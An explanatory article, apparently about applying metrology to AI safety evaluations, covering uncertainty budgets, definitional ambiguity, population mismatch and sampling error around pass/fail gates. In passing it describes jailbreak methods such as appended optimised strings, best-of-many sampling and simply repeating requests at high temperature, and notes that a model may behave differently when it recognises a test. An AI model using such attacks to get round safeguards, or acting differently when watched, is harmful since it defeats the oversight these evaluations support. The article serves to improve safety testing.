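# Measurement uncertainty in AI safety evaluations and their pass/fail thresholds

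## Why a test score needs an uncertainty before it meets a threshold

An AI safety evaluation is a test that measures something a model can do or tends to do, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes or the share of dangerous requests it answers. Developers and regulators compare the result with a *gate*, a fixed value that they set beforehand. They use the comparison to make a decision, usually whether a developer may release the model or must first strengthen its safeguards.

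Every evaluation result is an estimate that may differ from the true value. Metrology, the science of measurement, has methods for stating by how much, and for deciding what to do when a result falls near a limit. AI evaluation has adopted few of them. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers drafted, current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

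A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that has the same form as many pass/fail gates. An organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new "process analysis AI system". Testing and field data give a risk score of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

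The scenario is a few lines long and serves only to illustrate statistical reasoning. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and for an analysis of how uncertainties combine. In their case study of an AI reviewer of government tenders, they compare an inconsistency rate of 2.8% over 200 synthetic cases with a limit of 5%, and they describe interval estimates as part of the evidence. The short scenario gives no estimate of uncertainty, although its conclusion depends on one. If errors in the risk score are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance that the true risk exceeds 0.25 is about 1 in 4,000. If the standard deviation is 0.07, the chance is 16%. A reader cannot tell which case applies from the score and the threshold alone.

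### Capability gates and safeguard gates

A *capability gate* requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers the published policies of twelve developers. Most of these developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

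OpenAI applied this gate to its model Astra in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was already requiring its strictest security measures for work on the model, and on 7 August it had extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Two weeks after the report, following further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. According to the company, Astra could, with suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. This gate is described in words, without a number, so deciding whether a model meets it requires judgement. OpenAI also took precautions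 while it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold, which a simple comparison of a result with a threshold does not provide for.

A *safeguard gate* concerns how often a protection fails, and it usually has a numerical threshold. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark before deployment. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The company did not give the number of queries, an interval or a rule for results close to the limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI also does not specify whether the 1 in 20 includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In its framework of 30 June 2026,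 xAI (2026) replaced the 1 in 20 figure with acceptance criteria that include "a margin of security", but did not give the size of that margin.

A low score is reassuring on both capability and safeguard tests, but it can be too low for different reasons. On a capability test, the usual worry is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget did not bring out what the model can do. On a safeguard test, the worry is more often that the requests were milder than a determined attacker's, or that the grader missed harmful answers.

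### The basic terms, with a speed radar

Police who measure the speed of cars face the same problem. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes a guide for regulators and testing laboratories on deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement. The guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), uses the example of police enforcing a speed limit of 100 km/h.

The *measurand* is the quantity we intend to measure, here the speed of a particular car at a particular moment. It is a property of the car, and the display shows only an estimate of it. The measurand must be defined precisely enough to leave essentially one true value. The 1-in-20 limit lacked such a definition as long as nobody knew whether jailbreaks counted.

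Readings can have two kinds of error. *Random error* varies from one reading to the next, and averaging many readings reduces it. *Systematic error* pushes every reading the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. If a radar always reads 3 km/h too low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 3 km/h too low. The procedures that OIML publishes assume that the user has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. This is a much larger assumption for most AI evaluations than for a radar with a calibration certificate.

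The *standard uncertainty*, u, is the standard deviation that expresses how far the true value may plausibly lie from the estimate. The radar in the example has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, so u is about 1.9 km/h at a reading of 97 km/h. The *expanded uncertainty*, U, is u times a coverage factor, usually 2, which makes U about 3.9 km/h here. The reading plus or minus U gives a *coverage interval*, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Here the interval is roughly 93 to 101 km/h, and the probability is about 95% if the errors follow a bell curve. The reading of 97 km/h is under the speed limit, but part of the interval is above it.

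There are two ways to estimate u. A *Type A* evaluation uses the scatter in repeated observations, such as thirty readings of a car holding a steady speed. A *Type B* evaluation uses other information, such as the calibration certificate, the manufacturer's limits or an expert's judgement. The letters describe where the figure came from and do not correspond to random and systematic error, although people often read them that way.

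A comparison with a limit can go wrong in two directions. A car doing 102 km/h that is measured at 99 is a *false pass*, and a car doing 99 that is measured at 102 is a *false fail*. At an AI gate, a false pass mostly harms the public and a false fail mostly harms the developer. Leaving a gap, called a guard band, between the gate and the limit for the measured value can make either error rarer, but it makes the other more common.

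### An invented test

In a hypothetical example, a developer will release a model only if its harmful-compliance rate, the share of disallowed requests to which it gives harmful help, is at most 5%. The test has 400 disallowed requests, 10 in each of 40 topics, and the model responds once to each. An autograder, a second model that scores the responses, marks 14 of them as harmful.

| Item | Value |
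|---|---|
| Gate | harmful-compliance rate of at most 5% |
| Requests | 400 (40 topics of 10) |
| Responses per request | 1 |
| Responses marked harmful | 14 |
| Measured rate | 3.5% |

If the score alone is compared with the threshold, the model passes, since 3.5% is less than 5%. The gate allows 20 harmful responses in 400, so the model would have needed seven more to fail.

### What happens at the limit

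Whether a margin of that size is comfortable depends on the uncertainty. If a model's true rate is exactly at the 5% gate, it has no margin, and its measured rate will sometimes fall above the gate and sometimes below it. If the estimate scatters roughly symmetrically around the true rate, the model will pass about half the time. More generally, OIML states that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% close to a limit.

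One might expect a bigger test to help, but at the limit itself it does not. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved this for a gate that manufacturers use, a minimum of 1.33 for an index of how well a production process keeps within its tolerances. Translated to a failure rate, their formula is

P(pass) ≈ Φ( √n × (g − p) / σ )

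where n is the number of responses, g the gate, p the true rate, σ the standard deviation of a single response, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. When p equals g the bracket is zero whatever the value of n, and Φ(0) is one half. The proof requires that the estimate approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. A share of independent responses does so. It also requires a condition peculiar to the manufacturing index, which has no counterpart for a simple rate.

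A larger test narrows the zone around the gate where the result could easily go either way. The width of the zone shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. The next table gives the chance of passing the invented 5% gate, calculated from the binomial distribution under the simplifying assumptions that responses are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

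| True rate | 400 responses | 4,000 responses | 40,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 87% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5.0% | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| 5.1% | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| 6.0% | 23% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

The 56% is above half because a model with exactly 20 harmful responses out of 400 still passes. A model with a true rate of 6% exceeds the 5% limit by a fifth, yet a test of 400 responses passes it nearly one time in four. A test of 4,000 responses almost eliminates that risk. If the true rate is 5.1%, even 40,000 responses leave an 18% chance of a false pass, though such a small excess may matter little.

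AI models may often score close to their thresholds. Jiang and Yang examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts and found that values near the threshold were common. They suggest this is because producers balance quality against cost. AI developers have a similar incentive. If a team adjusts its safeguards only until the model passes, because each further refusal annoys legitimate users, the model will tend to end up just inside the limit.

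Systematic error makes the problem worse. Suppose the test reads one percentage point too low. A model with a true rate of 6% then scores like a model at 5% and passes half the time, whatever the sample size. A model at 5.5% scores like one at 4.5%, and a false pass becomes more likely as the developer collects more responses.

An interval shows how uncertain a score is. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) gives an example that compares one compliance score, with a 95% interval, to two illustrative policy thresholds. The whole interval clears the first threshold, so the outcome is "allow". The second threshold lies inside the interval, so the outcome is "escalate". The width of an interval also depends on assumptions. In the same example, a shortcut that treats the parts of the score as independent gives an interval from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11.0% too narrow. The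 score would therefore appear to clear some thresholds that lie inside the correct interval.

### Four sources of uncertainty

In the invented test, uncertainty about the 3.5% has four sources. The most familiar is *sampling*. The 400 requests stand in for all the disallowed requests the developer could have written, and a different 400 would have produced a different count. Even the same 400 might produce a different count on a second run, since a model often responds differently to the same words. The requests are also grouped into topics, and a model that complies with one request is likely to comply with others on the same topic, so the 400 requests carry less information than 400 unrelated ones would. Adding more requests of the same kind reduces sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the other three sources.

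*Population mismatch* is the difference between the test and how people use the model. Staff who write test requests do not write like attackers, who try again after a refusal and share what works. The model may also behave differently in use. xAI acknowledges that a system that recognises a testing environment may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. The *Singapore Consensus* lists external validity, or how well test results carry over to deployment, among the common weaknesses of existing benchmarks and audits.

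*Instrumentation* covers everything the tester uses to obtain and score the answers, including the autograder, the prompts, the software settings and the effort put into elicitation. Seven harmful responses missed by the autograder would be enough to turn the pass in the invented example into a fail. Results can also change greatly with simple aspects of the experimental set-up, as they did in evaluations of AI systems' values that the *Singapore Consensus* cites.

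The last source, *metric choice*, is the one that a plus-or-minus figure captures least well. Perrier argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose, and the same is true of a failure. The plain average gives a mild lapse and a usable weapons recipe the same weight. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks for concentrating on fixed metrics and so neglecting the likelihood and severity of harm, on which risk management in engineering depends. An average can also hide how failures are distributed across topics. If all 14 harmful responses came from two of the 40 topics, the measured rate would still be 3.5%, but the model would have complied with 14 of the 20 requests in those two topics.

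## Defining what is measured and for which population

Two of the four sources of uncertainty, metric choice and population mismatch, arise before testing begins, because they depend on what the tester decides to measure and for which population. The procedure therefore starts with a written definition of the measurand, detailed enough that two teams working separately would measure the same thing.

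Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on the research blog of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

### Writing the measurand

To define the harmful-compliance rate in the invented test, the hypothetical developer has to answer at least eight questions. The table lists the questions and the developer's written answers.

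| Element | Open question | Choice in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Does a partial answer count as harmful help? | Yes, if it would advance the harmful purpose |
| Rubric | By which criteria does the grader decide? | A written rubric with worked borderline cases |
| Attempts | One response per request, or several? | One |
| Attacker effort | Plain requests only, or automated attacks too? | Requests as users write them, without attack software |
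| Model version | Which release, with which settings? | The release candidate with its production settings |
| Safeguards | Are the filters around the model on or off? | On |
| User population | Whose requests, on which topics? | Disallowed requests from the public after release |
| Average or worst case | The mean over requests, or the worst topic? | The mean over requests |

For jailbreak tests, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose a short version of such a list. Their "probabilistic threat model" consists of the criteria for a successful attack, a distribution of attack goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for combining the results of several attempts. They argue that comparing attack success rates based on different definitions is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival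 on the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial would not fix.

A definition needs *construct validity* as well as precision, meaning that the score is good evidence about the concept people care about. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two teams using this definition would agree on the result, but it would not be evidence about safety.

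### Definitional uncertainty and the number of attempts

JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of metrology, defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of measurement uncertainty that results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", the quantity intended to be measured. This is the lowest uncertainty achievable in practice for any measurement of that quantity, so a better instrument or a larger sample cannot reduce the total below it.

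Suppose a traffic law sets a speed limit of 100 km/h without saying whether it applies to the speed at one instant or the average over a kilometre. A driver who briefly reaches 104 km/h but averages 97 breaks the limit under the first definition and keeps it under the second, and a more accurate radar would not settle which definition applies.

In AI testing, the number of attempts can open a much wider gap. Take the measured rate of 3.5% and suppose that the gate does not say whether an attacker may ask once or ten times. If request i has a probability pᵢ of drawing a harmful response on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

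rate over K attempts = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

If every request has an independent 3.5% chance of failing on each attempt, the share that fail at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.965^10, or about 30%. If 3.5% of the requests always fail and the others never do, the share stays at 3.5%. Other patterns fall in between.

| Pattern of failures | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
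| Every request fails 3.5% of the time | 3.5% | 30.0% |
| 35% of requests fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| 7% of requests fail half the time, the rest never | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 3.5% of requests always fail, the rest never | 3.5% | 3.5% |

No pattern with an average of 3.5% gives a ten-attempt rate outside the range between the top and bottom rows. The invented test cannot show which row applies, because the model responded only once to each request and the expected number of harmful responses is 14 in 400 under all four patterns. To find out, the developer would have to send the same requests repeatedly. Applying the 5% limit to ten attempts instead of one would also make the gate stricter. If every request failed equally often, the rate per attempt could be at most about 0.5%.

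Published comparisons have mixed up these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Adding an optimised string of characters to the request had a success rate of 31%, and varying the settings for generating text had a success rate of 89%. For the first attack, the experimenters took one response to each request. For the second, they took 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as harmful. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two figures therefore do not show which attack is more effective.

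Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random as it increases. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had a chance close to zero. The results therefore moved toward the upper rows of the table above, while the average hardly changed.

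Simply repeating a request was a strong attack. On a different set of 160 requests, sending each one unaltered 50 times at high temperature succeeded for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported success rates on the same requests of 31% with one response each and 88% with the best of 17 jailbreak methods, using about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, a pass/fail test based on one attempt per request provides little evidence about users who are willing to try repeatedly.

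### Whether tests measure the concept they name

A gate may also name a concept, such as refusal or bias, and let the developer choose the test. This is safe only if the available tests agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. After dropping four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose answer format distorted the results, they calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

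Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, consistently ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks of the same concept were close to zero or negative, so a model could do well on one refusal benchmark and poorly on another.

Shared answer format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks more strongly than shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with free responses. BBQ, a common benchmark of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ item states that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody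 can tell. A biased model may name the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

These results do not prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several dimensions, so two sound tests of it may disagree. But even if the benchmarks are well made, a rule that requires "a good score on a refusal benchmark" has no single measurand, and the developer's choice of benchmark can decide whether a model passes.

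*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) suggests that loose definitions are common in published benchmarks. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages cover papers published up to 2024 and are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

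*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports similar gaps in 210 safety benchmarks, though it describes its counts as indicative. About 79% used pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, and 68% tested only single exchanges. Just 38% based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for them.

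The requests can also fail to represent the concept being measured. The 160 requests in the repetition experiment came from a study that sorted them by the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly violate it if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were plainly harmless. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and treated them as a sign that the company's safeguards were weak. Many of the answers counted as successes may have been ones that OpenAI allowed.

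### Metric and threshold in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves the same choices open. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and tools for law enforcement, must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs its intended task, but gives no metric or figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that a developer must make to apply the requirement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. The paper calls these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also determines whose risks count.

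Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The makers of one app claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. If 200 people in 100,000 had the disease, that program would be right 99.8% of the time and miss all 200. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

A developer can instead report *recall*, the share of melanomas that the system catches, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. Many developers combine the two into one figure, the F-score, using a parameter that sets their relative weight. The parameter's effect is not linear, so an outsider can hardly work out how many false alarms the developer was willing to accept for each cancer caught. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting the metrics separately, but somebody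 must still weigh false alarms against missed cancers when setting a threshold for each metric.

The right threshold depends on how the software will be used. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should arguably do better than dermatologists, while software that supports a family doctor may be acceptable with a lower score. If the threshold is based on human performance, the developer must decide whether to use the average doctor or the best one. It is also open whether every group of patients has to meet the threshold or only the population as a whole. Because the measured value is uncertain, a complete threshold also states how much of its uncertainty interval must lie on the passing side.

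European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for this part of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to cover procedure and documentation, and to leave the hard judgements to developers and ultimately to enforcement agencies. If so, two companies could comply with the same standard and still measure different things.

### One definition, several, or an average

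A larger test would measure both the one-attempt and the ten-attempt rate more precisely, but someone would still have to decide which of them the gate should limit. If the tester can still ask the people who set the gate, it is best to settle the definition before anyone sees a result, because a developer who chooses afterwards can pick the definition under which the model passes.

Sometimes the developer can't settle on a single definition. The wording may already be law and have two plausible interpretations. People may also use the results for different purposes. A regulator worried about determined attackers wants the rate over many attempts, while a school buying a tutoring system may care about the rate for a single attempt. Or several respectable tests of the same concept may disagree, as the refusal benchmarks did. In these cases, the developer should report a separate result, with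 its own uncertainty, for each definition. The decision rule should specify in advance whether the model has to pass under all of them.

Averaging the rates from different definitions can hide a breach of the threshold. Suppose repeated runs of the invented test showed a rate of 6% over ten attempts, in addition to the 3.5% for one attempt. The mean is 4.75%, which is under the 5% threshold, but the model fails if the threshold applies to ten attempts. The mean also doesn't describe the rate for users who try once or for users who try ten times.

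Some metrologists would object that definitional uncertainty belongs in the calculation with the other uncertainties. JCGM defines it as a component of measurement uncertainty, and a tester who leaves it out reports an interval that is too narrow. Some vagueness remains in every definition, since no rubric anticipates every borderline answer. Sometimes there is also a correct reading that the tester doesn't know, such as what a regulator meant by a phrase, and it is then reasonable to assign a probability to each reading. A single combined figure is also easier to use than a list of results, and leaves less room for picking the convenient one.

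This argument works for small differences around an agreed definition, but works badly when the definition has two very different readings. If one-attempt and ten-attempt readings were equally likely and gave rates of 3.5% and 30%, their mean would be 16.75% and their standard deviation 13.25 points. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean would run from about −10% to 43%. That range includes impossible negative rates and hides the fact that the model passes on one reading and fails badly on the other.

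If every plausible interpretation of what is measured puts the result on the same side of the pass/fail threshold, treating the ambiguity as a variance term does little harm. If the results fall on both sides, the choice of interpretation determines the verdict, and someone with the authority to choose should do so openly. The developer in the invented test has done this by fixing the number of attempts and the other elements in the table, so they add no variance. Borderline answers remain, and they show up later as disagreement between graders.

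### How far results carry over to new conditions

Once the definition names a population, the tester can ask how far the test departs from it. The effect of that departure can be much larger than the noise between repeated runs. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a quite different kind of AI. The models in that study work out where a person is in a mine from the magnetic field that a smartphone records, since satellite signals do not reach underground. The measurand was precision, which is the share of the model's reports of a location that were correct, averaged with equal weight over all locations.

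The usual way to test such a model is to set aside a random part of the recordings and train on the rest. Platte and colleagues compared this with tests on a phone, a person and a date absent from the training data.

| Test data (historic silver mine) | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the training recordings | 0.992 |
| New phone | 0.797 |
| New person and new phone | 0.532 |
| New person and new phone, 34 months later | 0.422 |

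The first three figures are medians over the same 112 model configurations. The last is for the best-performing type of input and covers only the 42 of 95 location classes that the researchers could still reach, so the fall from 0.532 to 0.422 does not isolate the effect of ageing. Random guessing would score 0.024 on those 42 classes.

The usual random test puts neighbouring stretches of the same recording in both the training and the test data, so the model is tested on near-copies of its training data. Among the 96 configurations left after excluding an input that carried too little information, rank in the random test had practically no relation to rank with a new phone or a new person.

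Platte and colleagues treat each stage as having its own measurand, which is the same quantity under different declared conditions. Part of the apparent decline was a matter of definition. Across all 95 classes, precision for the best type of input fell from 0.656 with a new person at the time of training to 0.187 after 34 months. Of that 47-point fall, 23.5 points arose because 53 classes were no longer in use and the metric scored each as zero. Changes in the mine's magnetic signatures can account for at most about 23 points.

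Their uncertainty budget also supports the case for a variance term. For one candidate model with a median precision of 0.407, resampling the 42 classes gave a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.48. The interquartile range across repeated training runs was at most 0.015 for the stable configurations. The budget includes the choice of locations, which was the largest uncertainty they could quantify. A variance term suits this uncertainty because the locations vary around a common definition and every value in the interval is far above chance.

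The study is small, with only two people in each mine and a last stage that rests on two walks by one person. The size of the drops cannot be transferred to chatbots, but evaluators can use the same design by keeping a whole group of users, a language or a period out of the development data and measuring how the chatbot performs on it.

### Reweighting the test to match its users

If a test contains the right groups in the wrong proportions, the tester can reweight the results. The groups may be topics, languages or types of user. The estimated rate in deployment is the sum over groups of wₖ × rₖ, where rₖ is the rate the test found in group k and wₖ is that group's share of requests in deployment. Suppose a test finds harmful responses to 2% of English requests and 8% of requests in other languages, and three quarters of its requests are in English. The overall rate in the test is 3.5%.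 If only half of the requests in deployment are in English, the reweighted estimate is 5%.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends a related adjustment, which multiplies the share of unrefused requests in a category by the category's prevalence in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 95.1% on hate speech become about 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. For sexual content, with a refusal rate of 84.8% and a prevalence of 5.93%, the formula gives about 900 per 100,000. (The paper prints 120, which does not follow from its inputs.) The adjustment changes the measurand from a rate per disallowed request to a rate per query of any kind, so the result can look reassuringly small and is not comparable with a gate such as the invented 5%.

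Models with the same failure rate can differ in total potential harm. In the same paper's trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, two models each gave inadequate answers about suicide attempts in 12.5% of cases. From assumed usage figures, the paper estimates that the potential harm from one is about 14 times that from the other, mainly because far more teenagers use it. A regulator concerned with total harm and a developer concerned with a model's behaviour may therefore need different measurands.

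Reweighting assumes that the test requests in each group resemble the requests in that group during actual use. Many benchmarks give little reason to assume this. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their items, and that 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. They mention mathematics benchmarks built from an exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so the scores do not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

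Matching a test set to the population on one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that a test set can match the population by sex and by ethnicity and still contain too few Black women. A high error rate in that combined group would then go unnoticed.

### Groups missing from the test

Weighting cannot correct for a group that the test left out, because the test gives no rate for that group to multiply by a weight. If m is the missing group's share of requests in use and r is the rate among everyone else, the overall rate still lies between (1 − m)r and (1 − m)r + m, because the missing group's own rate must be between 0 and 100%.

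With r at 3.5%, the upper bound passes the 5% gate once m exceeds about 1.6%, so omitting a language that accounts for one request in fifty would be enough. This bound is harsh because it assumes that the missing group draws harmful help every time, which hardly any group will. If the tester can justify a lower ceiling on that group's rate, such as 20%, the group could make up as much as 9% of requests before the upper bound reached the gate. The ceiling needs evidence, such as a small test in that language or results from a similar model, and the report should state it as an assumption. Without such evidence, the developer can limit the claim to the groups in the test.

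### Users who look for the weak spots

Weights and bounds both assume that the mix of requests doesn't depend on the model, but attackers change the mix by concentrating on topics where the model complies. Suppose again that all 14 harmful responses in the invented test came from two of the 40 topics, a compliance rate of 70% on those topics. The two topics make up 5% of the test. If they made up 10% of the disallowed requests in use, the overall rate would double to 7% with no change in the model. The overall rate would exceed the gate's threshold once the two topics made up more than about 7% of those requests. An attacker who asked only about these topics would get harmful responses 70% of the time.

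A gate against such users needs a worst-case measurand, such as the highest rate in any topic, which is harder to estimate than an average. If the true rate were 3.5% in each of the 40 topics and responses were independent, the chance that at least one topic would show two or more harmful responses out of ten would be about 85%, so the worst topic would usually appear to have a rate of at least 20%. A developer can address this by retesting the worst-looking topics with new requests. Keller and colleagues list how to separate worst-case performance from average reliability among the open questions of AI measurement.

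Attackers may find worse failures outside a test than those on its worst topic. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 81% of 210 benchmarks cover only risks that their designers specified in advance. Evaluators should therefore state which users an uncertainty figure for population mismatch covers.

### The figure for the invented test

The invented test weights its 40 topics equally, while the measurand is an average over the requests that the public will send. To estimate the effect of this difference, the hypothetical developer recalculates the rate with several topic mixes that seem plausible, based on logs from an earlier model and the judgement of staff who handle abuse reports. The rate changes by at most 1.5 percentage points, to between 2.0% and 5.0%. The least favourable mix alone would eliminate the margin below the gate.

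These are limits, and an uncertainty budget needs a standard deviation. When nothing else is known about where a value lies between two limits, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, considers a rectangular distribution a reasonable default. Such a distribution, also called uniform, gives every value between the limits the same probability. If the limits are a distance a on either side of the centre, its variance is a²/3, and the standard uncertainty is

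u = a / √3 = 1.5 / √3 ≈ 0.87 percentage points

This is a Type B evaluation. If the developer had reason to think mixes near the middle were more likely, a triangular distribution would be a better model, and u would fall to 1.5/√6, or 0.61 points. If the plausible mixes had centred on 4.5% instead of 3.5%, the developer should have corrected the estimate first and then stated the uncertainty around the corrected value.

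Better information about users could reduce the 0.87 points. The figure covers ordinary variation in what the public asks, but not attackers who concentrate on the weakest topic. The developer would need a separate worst-case test for them.

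## Estimating sampling error

The invented test's rate of 3.5% (14 harmful responses to 400 requests) depends partly on which requests the developer used and on the single response sampled for each. This dependence causes *sampling error*, which is the easiest of the four sources of uncertainty to estimate because the scatter in the results is direct evidence of it. Estimating it from that scatter is a Type A evaluation, and statisticians call the resulting standard uncertainty a *standard error*.

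*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the formulas that much current practice follows, most of which were already familiar in the social sciences. Most later work deals with cases where those formulas fail, such as small tests and tests built from a few groups of related questions. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of this research, the tools already exist but are unevenly adopted.

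### A fixed list of questions or a sample

The tester first has to decide whether to measure performance on only the questions in the test or on a wider set that they sample. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set of test questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test *generalized accuracy*.

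Suppose a regulator published a list of 400 forbidden requests and limited the harmful-compliance rate on exactly those. The only sampling error would then come from variation in the model's responses. If the limit instead applied to whatever the public asks, the choice of test requests would also add sampling error.

Two variances describe this. Let B be the variance between questions, meaning how much the probability of failure differs from one question to the next. Let W be the variance within questions, meaning how much a single response to the same question varies on average. With n questions and K responses to each, the squared standard errors are

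benchmark accuracy: u² = W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: u² = (B + W/K) / n

Miller derived the second formula by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". Repeating the same questions many times brings the value of the first formula close to zero, but the value of the second never falls below B/n.

With one response per question, we can estimate the sum B + W but not B and W separately. The usual standard error includes both, so it is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The usual method gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method that used repeated responses. Two models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

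The hypothetical test is meant to measure the rate over requests from the public, so the developer needs the formula for generalized accuracy. Most safety gates need the same formula, because attackers are not limited to the test's questions. The formula assumes that requests are drawn at random, but the developer's staff did not choose them that way, so the separate estimate for population mismatch has to cover the difference.

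### The standard error of a rate

For independent yes/no results, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the rate. With one response to each request, the standard error is therefore

u = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.035 × 0.965 / 400 ) ≈ 0.92 percentage points

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 1.7% to 5.3%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a nearly normal distribution. The approximation is rough with only 14 failures, because the count cannot fall below zero but can rise well above 14, which makes its distribution lopsided.

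In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, and counted how often each type of confidence interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the test's own results, also contained it too rarely.

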